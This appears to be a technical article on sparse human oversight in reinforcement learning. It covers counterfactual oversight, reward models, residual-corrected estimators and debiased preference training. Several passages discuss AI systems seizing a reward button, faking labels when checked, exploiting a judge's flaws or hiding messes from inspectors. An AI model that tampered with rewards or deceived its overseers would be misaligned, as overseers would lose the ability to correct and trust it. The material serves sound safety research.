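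With a strong predictor, every failure means either that the prediction was wrong or that the person would have made the same mistake. Christiano proposed testing whether the machine or a person deciding on the spot better predicts the verdict people reach after long deliberation. If the machine does, the case for having a person approve each decision in real time is much weaker. But Christiano acknowledged that the coin gives a system no reason to cooperate. A capable system with a motive to exclude people would have about as many opportunities to do so as before.

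### Choosing the checks after the system has acted

Christiano applied the same lottery to training under the name "counterfactual oversight". Developers normally train a system on a set of labeled examples and then put it to use. The system may then encounter cases unlike any in the training set, and it may have learned a pattern that held only in the training data. Under counterfactual oversight, the system keeps learning while in use, and any case it handles may become a training example. The developer draws the lottery after the system has acted, so the system has no information when it acts about whether the case will be used for training.

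If the system cannot predict which cases will be checked, it cannot systematically behave well on those and badly on the rest.

However, the guarantee is only about averages, and a small number of checks can easily miss a problem. If a system goes wrong in 5% of cases, ten random checks will find no failures about 60% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 checks with no failures. An error that occurs once in a million decisions could go unchecked for years. Christiano also considered checking high-stakes decisions more often than others.

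Christiano thought most applications would never need the full procedure, and he would have been surprised if anyone needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose training examples. His purpose was to learn whether supervised learning could control very powerful systems at all. If a fairly cheap procedure remains sound however capable the learner becomes, misleading patterns in the training data and the cost of labels are unlikely to rule out this kind of control.

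### Why ALBA needed rare rewards

In February 2016, Christiano published ALBA, a proposal for training capable AI systems that stay aligned with what people want. A person first oversees the training of a fairly weak system. Many copies of that system then work together to oversee the training of a stronger one, and the process repeats. The overseer is meant to be more capable than the learner because it thinks much more about each decision, which also makes it far more expensive to run.

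In ALBA the learner therefore sees its reward only with some small probability $\varepsilon$, which plays the role of $p$ above. Let an episode cost $c$ to run and $C$ to supervise. The average cost per episode is $c+\varepsilon C$, and supervision costs about as much as the learner itself when

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{c}{C}$$

If supervising an episode costs 1,000 times as much as running it, the affordable rate of supervision is about 0.1% of episodes. Supervising 1% would make supervision ten-elevenths of the total cost.

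Plain weighting would defeat the purpose. Suppose training needs $n$ labels, however thinly they are spread. At rate $\varepsilon$ the developer must run $n/\varepsilon$ episodes, for a total cost of

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon}\,(c+\varepsilon C)=\frac{nc}{\varepsilon}+nC$$

which is $2nC$ when $\varepsilon=c/C$. Supervising every episode would need only $n$ episodes and cost $n(c+C)$, or about half as much. Rare rewards make ALBA cheaper only if the learner gets something from the episodes without rewards and so needs fewer labels in total.

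### The definition of May 2016

In May 2016 Christiano posed that requirement as a general research problem that people could work on without caring about ALBA. The name "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" comes from semi-supervised learning, where an algorithm learns, for example, to classify images from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In the reinforcement learning version, the system sees its reward on only some episodes, but its performance counts on all of them. The system either sees rewards on randomly chosen episodes (the random variant) or requests them itself (the active variant).

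Christiano suggested scoring algorithms by

$$N+1000F$$

where $N$ is the number of training episodes, $F$ is the number of times the system receives feedback, and a lower score is better. One piece of feedback costs as much as a thousand episodes. The baseline is an ordinary algorithm that ignores the unlabelled episodes. Here is how the score would work out for an imaginary task that an ordinary algorithm can learn from 1,000 rewarded episodes:

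| Method | $N$ | $F$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm, every reward shown | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Baseline, 10% of rewards shown | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Baseline, 0.1% of rewards shown | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Method that needs only 50 rewards | 10,000 | 50 | 60,000 |

Showing rewards less often never helps the baseline. A method that learns from unlabelled episodes can do far better on this score even if it needs ten times as many episodes as the fully labelled algorithm.

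One of Christiano's 2016 suggestions for beating the baseline was to reduce the variance of the "normalized feedback estimator", which is the weighted label $IR/p$ and is already unbiased. Christiano also described an algorithm that reduces the variance using side information that is easy to obtain.

Christiano also wanted such algorithms because of how they could affect what a system learns to pursue. If a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to increase the number of presses, so a sufficiently capable robot might do best by seizing the button. Christiano argued that the button should be evidence about the goal, not the goal itself. Semi-supervised learning seems to encourage this because nobody presses the button in most episodes, but the robot's performance in them still counts. To do well in those episodes, the robot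 has to work out what made the rewarded ones good.

The argument depends on how the algorithm generalises, and rare rewards alone don't guarantee the result. If a system can fake a good label whenever a check takes place, inverse-probability weighting multiplies each faked label by $1/p$, so on average training reinforces the faking as strongly as full labelling would. A system could also learn from the same evidence that its goal is whatever the button would register if someone pressed it, and it would then still have a reason to tamper with the button.

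### Scalable oversight in "Concrete Problems"

A month later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) brought the idea to a wider audience. The paper lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning. One is scalable oversight, where the designer knows the right objective, or can at least evaluate it, but it is impractical to do so often. The part on semi-supervised reinforcement learning falls under this problem and draws heavily on the essay by Christiano, who was one of the paper's six authors.

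Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. The designer would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody will do that inspection for every training episode, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to get, such as whether any dirt is visible. These signals are incomplete. For example, the robot should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones, and a dirt detector can't distinguish the two.

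In this setting, much of the agent's task is to find proxies, which are easily measured signals that predict a reward that is hard to measure, and to learn when to trust them. A cleaning robot might discover that asking the user "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt predicts the user's answer. Amodei and colleagues argue that using proxies this way could also discourage deception. A robot whose goal was to leave no visible dirt could sweep the mess under the rug. But if the robot uses visible dirt only to predict the inspection result, hiding the mess gains it nothing and ruins a useful source of information, provided the inspector looks under the rug.

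The proposals suggest several ways to use the unlabelled episodes. A developer could train a model to predict the missing rewards and give its estimates less weight than true rewards because they are less certain. The system could request rewards for the events it finds most informative. An algorithm can also use unlabelled episodes to learn to predict how the world responds to actions, even when they don't show whether the outcome was good. The toy example was an Atari game in which the system rarely receives the score directly but can learn to read it off the screen. To make the example more like a safety problem, the designer could let the system alter the displayed score without changing the real one.

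For a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues proposed showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or swinging up a pendulum, and testing whether an algorithm could learn nearly as quickly as if it saw every reward. The baseline would take about ten times as many episodes, so success would mean learning almost ten times faster than the baseline. They thought this was quite likely because the rewards in these tasks are so simple. They suggested trying Atari games next, and then tasks such as robot locomotion with people giving the rewards.

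No one appears to have published the result of the 10% experiment, though someone did build environments for it. The page *rl agents* on Martin Thoma's website lists SemisuperPendulumRandom, SemisuperPendulumNoise and SemisuperPendulumDecay among the contents of OpenAI Gym, which was a widely used collection of reinforcement learning tasks. Judging by its name, the first hid rewards at random. The list includes no learning results for them.

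The next set of safety benchmarks, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), contained small grid-based tasks for several of the problems on the 2016 list. It left out scalable oversight, which it described as important but harder to specify in a grid. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studied the active variant in theory, using systems that lose points each time they see a reward, much as Christiano's score subtracts 1,000 for each piece of feedback. It showed that computing the exact value of seeing a reward is intractable even for repeated choices among a few options with unknown payoffs, and so it tested rules of thumb instead. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) continued this work on small problems.

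### Learning where no rewards are available

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, cited both Christiano and "Concrete Problems" and presented what they called the first method for the problem. In their version of the problem, however, the reward was available in some settings and never in others, rather than hidden on random episodes. A self-driving car, for instance, might receive rewards on a closed course but not on public roads.

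Their method, S3G, has three steps:

1. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning in the settings with rewards.
2. Record that policy's behaviour and treat it as a demonstration of how to do the task.
3. In the settings without rewards, alternate between inferring a reward function that would explain the demonstrations and training a new policy to maximise it.

The third step uses a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal behind demonstrations of good behaviour. These demonstrations usually come from a human expert, but here they come from the system's own earlier training.

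Finn and colleagues tested S3G in simulation. A point-shaped robot had to get around an obstacle, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target despite changes in its mass, and a cheetah-like robot had to jump a wall. The settings without rewards were harder. For example, the wall was 0.5 metres high instead of 0.2. The table shows success rates over a wide range of conditions. "Reward regression" means training a network to predict the reward from labelled examples and then using its predictions elsewhere. The last column shows results for a policy that had access to the true reward everywhere.

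| Task | Trained only where rewards were available | Reward regression | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Arm with varying mass | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Cheetah jump | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In a fourth task, where the arm had to find its target in a camera image, S3G raised the success rate from 69% to 92%. The experiments were small, with 200 to 600 labelled samples and 300 to 1,400 unlabelled ones per task.

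S3G clearly benefited from experience without rewards. But part of its advantage may have had little to do with missing labels, because on two of the tasks it beat the policy trained with every true reward. Finn and colleagues attribute this to better "shaping", meaning that the inferred reward gave more useful guidance along the way.

Inverse-probability weighting could not have solved this version of the problem, because an episode on a public road has zero chance of receiving a label and no weight can make up for that. Any method in this setting has to assume that what it learned about the reward from labeled episodes also holds for unlabeled ones. Choosing which episodes to label at random removes the need for that assumption, so the 10% experiment would not have tested it.

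### A reward model from human comparisons

Christiano had sketched another approach before the 2016 definition. If people rate a question-answering system's answers, old ratings go out of date as the answers change, and continually rating new ones is expensive. Christiano suggested training a second network alongside the system to predict the ratings, and using its predictions as the system's training signal. He also thought comparisons between answers might work better than absolute scores, because people would otherwise have to keep adjusting their scale as the system improved.

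In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work on much harder tasks. Their method runs three processes at once:

- The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise the reward model's predictions.
- People watch pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better one.
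- The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, using the formula that Lambert's textbook gives for language models.

The policy never receives the true reward. With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks, including a simple pendulum. People typically took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 took less than an hour. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, which a program generated from the true reward, the method did slightly better than training on that reward directly.

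Atari games were harder. The researchers used 5,500 human comparisons per game. In BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 synthetic comparisons matched or nearly matched training on the true score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the method improved a great deal but never did as well as training on the true score. In Q*bert, it failed to get past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

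The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. Overall, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that this reduced the feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000.

One of their side experiments comes close to the missing 10% test. Instead of using comparisons, they trained the reward model to predict the true total reward of each clip. The model therefore learned from a small share of the real rewards, though for short clips rather than whole episodes. This worked much worse than comparisons on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size. On Atari, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach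 was consistently better.

The method trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, rather than choosing clips at random. It did not reweight the answers to correct for this selection. On some tasks, selecting clips this way did worse than random selection.

### Why reward models became the usual answer

Each label is much more useful when it trains a reward model. Under plain weighting, a label contributes to one update, whereas a comparison used to train the reward model affects the grade of every later episode. The policy can also train on unlabelled episodes, using the reward model's grades.

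The approach also suits people and existing software. Christiano and colleagues found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when assigning absolute scores, but the weighted estimator needs a numerical score for each checked episode. Once a reward model is in place, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, so developers can use whichever algorithm they already have.

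Later work found similar benefits when a system learns only from stored recordings. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), policies that imitated recorded behaviour scored one-third to two-thirds as high as policies trained on true rewards. Reward models trained on the same annotations closed much of that gap.

In exchange, developers gave up the guarantee that the training signal is right on average, and a policy could learn bad behavior from the reward model's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains, as they would under counterfactual oversight.

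## Can a cheap predictor cut the noise without adding bias?

A developer can grade every episode with a reward model and use weighted expert labels only to correct those grades. The combined signal is as unbiased as plain weighting, and the noise that sparse checking adds then depends on how far the model's grades are from the expert labels.

### The guess plus a weighted correction

Let $f$ be a cheap predictor's guess at an episode's label, such as a score from a reward model or an AI judge. The residual is $R-f$, the amount by which the guess was off. The residual-corrected estimator is

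$$\hat R=f+\frac{I}{p}(R-f)$$

An unchecked episode gets the predictor's guess as its score. Suppose an AI judge gives an answer 0.7, an expert would give it 0.9, and the probability of an expert check is 1%. The answer scores 0.7 if it isn't checked and 0.7 + 100 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 20.7 if it is. The expected score is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 20.7 = 0.9, which equals the expert's score.

The proof works as it does for plain weighting, with the episode and its label held fixed:

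$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R\mid\tau,R]=f+\frac{p}{p}(R-f)=R$$

The guess $f$ cancels out, so the proof holds even if $f$ is inaccurate, as long as the developer commits to $f$ before the check. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) makes the same argument for opinion polls, where the average guess plus the average error of the guesses equals the average answer, however biased the guesses are.

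The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathbb{E}[(R-f)^2]\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)$$

This is the formula for a constant baseline with $f$ in place of $b$. A constant baseline predicts the same value for every episode, and a better predictor can reduce the noise further because its predictions vary with the labels. Only the residual is multiplied by $1/p$. The part of the label that $f$ cannot predict from the information available before the check is still magnified, which limits how far any predictor can reduce the noise.

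### Good, useless and wrong predictors

In the pass/fail example, 80% of episodes pass and experts check 1% of 100,000 episodes. The table shows how several predictors affect the estimated pass rate. The predictor that is right 95% of the time makes mistakes equally often on passing and failing episodes.

| Predictor | Pass rate by its guesses alone | Mean squared residual | Variance per episode | Standard error (points) |
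|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($f=0$) | n/a | 0.80 | 79.36 | 2.8 |
| Always guesses 0.8 | 80% | 0.16 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| Right 95% of the time | 77% | 0.05 | 5.11 | 0.7 |
| Passes a random 80% | 80% | 0.32 | 31.84 | 1.8 |
| Passes everything | 100% | 0.20 | 19.96 | 1.4 |
| Always gives the opposite verdict | 20% | 1.00 | 99.16 | 3.1 |

After correction, every row gives an estimate that averages 80%. With the good predictor, about 1,000 labels give as precise an estimate as roughly 3,100 would without it. The random predictor gives an estimate with twice the variance of one based on a constant guess, even though its pass rate is exactly right, because its guesses vary independently of the labels. A correct average pass rate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a predictor to be useful.

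The same arithmetic applies when a policy exploits a flaw in the predictor. If an AI judge scores a failing answer 1 because of a flattering phrase, the answer counts as 1 when unchecked and as 1 − 100 = −99 when checked. Its expected value is 0, the correct label.

Scaling the guesses limits the damage from a poor predictor. Let $\bar R$ and $\bar f$ be the average label and average guess from earlier batches, and replace $f$ by

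$$\bar R+\lambda(f-\bar f),\qquad \lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

If the two averages are accurate, the best weight $\lambda^*$ reduces the mean squared residual to $(1-\rho^2)\mathrm{Var}(R)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between guess and label. For the random predictor, $\lambda^*$ is 0, which gives the constant guess again, with a variance of 16.0. For the good predictor, $\lambda^*$ is 0.81, and the variance falls from 5.11 to 4.41. For the predictor that always gives the opposite verdict, $\lambda^*$ is $-1$, which reverses its verdicts and makes them all correct, so the variance falls to 0.16, the same as with full labelling.

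Fixing $f$ before the check matters most when the same labels also train the predictor. Suppose a developer trains a reward model until it reproduces all 1,000 of a batch's labels, and the model predicts a pass for every other episode. Every residual on the checked episodes is then zero, so the correction is zero and the estimated pass rate is 99.8%. The simplest remedy is to correct each batch's estimate with its new labels before training the predictor on them. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) describes another remedy, Cross-PPI, which splits the labels into parts and computes each part's correction using a predictor trained on the other parts.

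### Applying the correction to a policy gradient

In training, the developer multiplies the corrected value by $S$, with a baseline $b$ subtracted as usual:

$$\Big[f-b+\frac{I}{p}(R-f)\Big]S$$

This averages to the policy gradient under full labelling. Its variance, summed over the parameters, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\lVert S\rVert^2\big]-\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2+\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)\mathbb{E}\big[(R-f)^2\lVert S\rVert^2\big]$$

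The baseline now affects only the noise that full labelling would have had. If the size of $S$ is unrelated to the reward and the checking rate is 1%, the 95% predictor gives a gradient with about 32 times the variance of full labelling, compared with 100 times for the best constant baseline.

Using the checks to measure the judge's average error and subtracting that from every grade would correct the average reward but would not help training, because a constant shift does not change the expected policy gradient. Suppose the judge overrates long answers by 0.2, rates short ones correctly, and sees equal numbers of each. The average error is 0.1, and subtracting it from every grade still leaves long answers overrated by 0.2 relative to short ones.

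Mozer found the same problem in randomised experiments where a model scores the outcomes. If researchers apply one pooled correction to the treated and untreated groups, the estimated effect is off by the difference between the model's average errors in the two groups, however many labels they collect. In training, correcting each checked episode separately avoids this, because each residual is multiplied by that episode's own $S$.

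### Christiano's chain of side information

In February 2016, Christiano proposed using side information in this way, with a chain of increasingly expensive labels instead of a single predictor. For example, $f^1$ might be an AI judge's score, $f^2$ a five-minute review, and $f^3$ the full expert label $R$. Every episode gets $f^1$, a random sample gets $f^2$, and a smaller random sample gets $f^3$. If the probability of obtaining $f^3$ is $\varepsilon$, the correction for the last step is

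$$\frac{f^3-f^2}{\varepsilon}$$

when the developer obtains $f^3$, and zero otherwise. Its average is $f^3-f^2$. With $p_2$ as the probability of the five-minute review, the whole chain is

$$f^1+\frac{I_2}{p_2}(f^2-f^1)+\frac{I_3}{\varepsilon}(f^3-f^2)$$

The intermediate terms cancel on average, leaving $f^3$. The large weight $1/\varepsilon$ now applies only to the difference between a quick review and a full one.

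Suppose the mean squared difference is 0.10 between the judge and the expert, 0.08 between the judge and the quick review, and 0.02 between the quick review and the expert. Correcting the judge's scores directly with expert labels at $\varepsilon=1\%$ adds a variance of 0.10 × 99 = 9.9. Adding quick reviews of 10% of episodes as an intermediate step reduces this to 0.08 × 9 + 0.02 × 99 = 2.7, if the judge–review and review–expert differences are uncorrelated.

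The quick reviews also take reviewer time. If a full review takes an hour, spending the same total time on full reviews alone would raise $\varepsilon$ to about 1.8% and reduce the added variance to 5.4. The chain still adds less variance in this example, but it would not if the quick reviews took much longer.

An intermediate signal can make the estimate noisier if the developer puts it into the formula regardless of its accuracy, contrary to Christiano's argument that such signals could only help. A hasty reviewer whose verdicts have a mean squared difference of 0.15 from the expert's would add at least 14.85 to the variance, which is worse than having no quick reviews.

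The claim does hold if each $f^k$ is the best possible forecast of the final label given everything known at that stage. Later revisions to the forecast are then uncorrelated with earlier ones, so the squared differences add up exactly as 0.08 and 0.02 do above. The chain splits a fixed total into parts and gives the earlier parts smaller weights. A useless signal would leave the forecast unchanged, so it would add nothing to the total.

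This argument also assumes that the signal is free, that the developer obtains it at least as often as the expert label, and that collecting it doesn't change how the system behaves. Learned forecasts only approximate the ideal ones, so a new signal can increase the noise while the predictor is still learning to use it.

### Surveys, missing data and prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians had the single-predictor formula forty years earlier. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published it in 1976 as the difference estimator, according to Mozer. A survey office has some information about every member of the population, such as census records. It uses a model to predict everyone's answer, then corrects the average prediction with the residuals of the people it interviews. A later version, the generalised regression estimator, also scales the predictions by a coefficient that plays the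 role of $\lambda$.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, brought the method to machine learning. They wanted scientists to be able to use large numbers of model predictions, for example about protein structures, without inheriting the model's mistakes. With $N$ predictions and $n$ separate labelled examples, they estimate an average by

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-f_i)$$

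and its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-f)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}$$

When $N$ is much larger than $n$, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the residuals. The variance of the residual appears here instead of its mean square because the formula divides by the actual number of labels, so a constant error in the predictor adds no noise. The predictor that passes everything would therefore do as well as the one that always predicts 0.8.

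Mozer argues that the machine-learning literature has not fully acknowledged how much of this comes from survey sampling. Angelopoulos and colleagues did identify their formula for an average as the difference estimator, and extended the idea to other quantities. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) likewise notes that survey work mostly estimates averages and totals, while prediction-powered inference also covers quantities such as regression coefficients.

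A regression coefficient is the value at which the average gradient of a loss is zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore compute the gradient with the predictor's guesses and correct it by a residual, which is now the difference between the gradients with true and guessed labels. A training algorithm can use this correction at every step.

### What "doubly robust" adds when the probability is known

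Research on missing medical data separately led to the same formula. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) recounts how Robins and Rotnitzky recognised that weighted estimators did not use all the information in the data. In 1994, Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao found better estimators using the theory of efficiency bounds, which give the lowest variance an estimator can reach in large samples. Their solution adds a prediction to the weighted estimate. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) connects this work to prediction-powered inference and explains that it also covers cases where the chance of observing a label varies with known characteristics.

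Medical researchers usually have to estimate both the probability of observing an outcome and the outcome itself. A doubly robust estimator approaches the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. *Causal Inference* (2017) explains that the residual-corrected estimator is doubly robust, and that it also reaches the efficiency bound if both models are correct.

The reason is easiest to see from the bias. Let $p$ be the true checking probability and $\hat p$ the one the code uses. If the check is independent of the label given the information that determined $p$, the average error for an episode is

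$$\Big(\frac{p}{\hat p}-1\Big)(R-f)$$

This is zero if $\hat p=p$, whatever the guesses are. It also averages to zero if $f$ is the expected label given the same information, even when $\hat p$ is wrong.

A developer who runs the lottery knows $p$ and already has an unbiased estimate. Double robustness then protects against errors in the recorded $p$. When reviewers in the flagged-episode example randomly skipped a fifth of the unflagged checks, plain weighting gave 0.688 instead of 0.85. The doubly robust estimate would still average 0.85 if the guess for each unflagged episode were 0.9, the group's true average, and 0.841 if the guess were 0.85.

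This protection does not hold when reviewers pick episodes by how they look, because the checks then depend on something that neither $\hat p$ nor $f$ takes into account. When reviewers checked 14% of bad unflagged episodes and 4% of good ones, the plain estimate was also 0.688, and guessing 0.9 for every unflagged episode did not change it.

Double robustness is also less reassuring when both models are wrong. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated a population with a true average of 210, in which the half who responded averaged 200 and the half who didn't averaged 220. The analyst saw distorted versions of the characteristics that determined both the outcome and the chance of responding, so both models were moderately wrong but looked acceptable on standard checks. None of the doubly robust methods they tried did better than predicting the missing values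 by regression. Small estimated probabilities caused much of the trouble. This result is a good reason for caution with user feedback, where the chance of responding has to be estimated, but it doesn't apply to a lottery whose probabilities the developer set.

Richardson and Rotnitzky also describe a result that favours using the known probabilities. Robins and Ritov (1997) considered data in which the chance of observing an outcome depends on many continuous characteristics, and the outcome may depend on them in complicated ways. They proved that no estimator that ignores the known probabilities can be uniformly reliable, meaning that no sample size is large enough for every possible case. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which uses them, is uniformly reliable in this setting. A reward model trained only to fit the labels ignores the probabilities, so a developer has no comparable guarantee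 about its average error, however good the model is.

### Three gradients in one training step

Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, turned the correction into a general training method, PP-SSL. A fixed "teacher" model guesses labels for a large amount of unlabelled data, and a "student" model trains on the guesses together with a few true labels. At each step the algorithm computes three gradients:

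- $g_L$ uses a small labelled batch and its true labels.
- $\tilde g_L$ uses the same batch with the teacher's guesses in place of the true labels.
- $\tilde g_U$ uses a large unlabelled batch with the teacher's guesses.

The student then takes a step along

$$g_L+\lambda(\tilde g_U-\tilde g_L)$$

If both batches come from the same distribution, $\tilde g_U$ and $\tilde g_L$ have the same average, so the bracket averages zero and the total is unbiased for any $\lambda$ fixed in advance. At $\lambda=0$ the student trains only on the true labels. At $\lambda=1$ the step is the teacher's gradient on the unlabelled batch plus the average residual gradient on the labelled one.

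Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the true-label gradient for one example, $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the residual gradient, and $r$ the ratio of labelled to unlabelled examples. Shoham and colleagues prove a bound on the variance that is smallest at

$$\lambda^*=\frac{1}{1+r}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

With 100 unlabelled examples for each labelled one and a residual variance a quarter of $\sigma^2$, this formula gives a best weight of 0.79. The bound includes a factor of 4, so it proves an improvement over training on true labels alone only when $\sigma_e^2$ is less than about a third of $\sigma^2$. The actual variance may fall even when the bound does not guarantee it.

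Nobody knows $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ in advance, so PP-SSL adjusts $\lambda$ during training. After each step, the algorithm moves $\lambda$ in the direction that would have made the last combined gradient shorter, while keeping $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The combined gradient has the same expected value for any $\lambda$, so a shorter gradient on average means less variance. The new $\lambda$ applies only to the next batch, which keeps the gradient unbiased.

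The experiments used teachers that were good on one part of the data and poor on another:

- **Synthetic data.** The student had 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples. The teacher knew the true rule for 80% of cases but made a consistent error on the rest. Standard semi-supervised training did worse on those remaining cases than training on the 20 labels alone. PP-SSL tended to do best there, especially when the teacher's error was large.
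- **House prices.** With about 100 labelled and 18,000 unlabelled examples, PP-SSL did about as well as a version with a precomputed $\lambda$. Both tended to beat the other methods as the teacher got worse.
- **Ages from photographs.** With about 700 labelled and 16,500 unlabelled faces, PP-SSL had a noticeable advantage over the precomputed $\lambda$. The teacher had seen few people under 30, and standard semi-supervised training again did worse than using the labels alone.
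- **Image classification.** The teacher had trained on clean pictures, while the dogs, cats and deer in the test were corrupted. PP-SSL had the highest accuracy overall and on the corrupted classes, and similar accuracy to the other methods on clean ones.

These are supervised tasks with a fixed data distribution and a fixed teacher. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps changing the distribution of episodes. Random checks on fresh episodes handle that, because the checked and unchecked episodes in each batch come from the same policy. The predictor can also change between batches without causing bias, although the convergence proof for PP-SSL assumes a fixed predictor.

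### Correcting an AI judge's preferences

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons between two answers without a separate reward model. It measures how much more the policy favours answer 1 over answer 2 than a fixed reference model does:

$$m=\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\Big]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss $\ell$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ if the labeler preferred answer 1 and $\log(1+e^{m})$ if the labeler preferred answer 2.

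Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, corrected this loss for cases where an AI judge supplies most of the labels. With $N$ pairs labelled by the judge and $n$ pairs labelled by people, their debiased DPO minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j(\text{AI})-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big[\ell_i(\text{AI})-\ell_i(\text{human})\big]$$

The judge also labels the human-labelled pairs, so the bracket measures how much its verdict changes the loss. The weight $w_i$ is the probability that the model behind the AI-labelled data would write both answers, divided by the probability that the source of the human-labelled data would. The loss needs this density ratio because the human labels may come from an older dataset with different kinds of answers. A developer who picks pairs uniformly at random from a single pool can set every $w_i$ to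 1.

The correction is zero when the judge and the person agree. If the judge prefers answer 1 and the person prefers answer 2, the bracket equals $-m$, so the correction adds $w_im$ to the loss and training pushes $m$ down. This push does not weaken as $m$ falls, so a flexible enough model could lower the loss without limit by memorising the disagreements. Xia and colleagues assume bounded rewards in their theory, which rules this out, and their algorithm stops after a set number of steps.

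The experiments tested the method on completing film reviews with positive sentiment, summarising posts, and answering in a dialogue. In each task, the AI judge was given a known bias towards the first answer listed, towards longer summaries, or towards answers to which it assigned higher probability. By default, 20% of the pairs had target labels, which came from other models instead of people. A sentiment model labelled the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the other tasks. The judge agreed with the target labels 63% to 67% of the time.

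| Task and evaluator | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Haiku | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Haiku | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The figures are win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against the dataset's own answers for the other tasks. Debiased DPO closed 29% to 55% of the gap between mixed labels and a full set of target labels. The dialogue results are the least certain, with margins of error of just under 2 points. Each result comes from a single trained policy, so the margins account only for the choice of test prompts.

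On summaries, estimating the density ratios instead of setting them all to 1 raised the win rate judged by Haiku only from 74.0% to 74.6%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the correction for disagreements. With target labels on 5% of pairs, debiased DPO gained 2.4 points with Haiku as the judge and 0.4 with GPT-6 Luna.

Other methods correct different parts of the pipeline. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines a preference model's predictions with weighted residuals to estimate how often people would prefer a new policy's answers to the reference model's. The estimate converges to the true rate if either the preference model or the estimated reference policy is correct. *ABC-Align* (2026) trains a reward model with human labels on 1% to 10% of the data.

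### Cheap simulators as predictors

A predictor can also be a cheap version of the whole environment. Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, considered robots for which realistic episodes are expensive and rough simulations are nearly free. Let $X^h$ be an episode's contribution to the policy gradient in the realistic environment and $X^l$ the contribution of a matching episode in the rough one. Their estimator is

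$$X^h+c\,(X^l-\mu^l)$$

where $\mu^l$ is the average of $X^l$, estimated from many extra rough simulations. The bracket averages zero, so a fixed $c$ adds no bias. The best $c$ reduces the variance by a factor of $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X^h$ and $X^l$.

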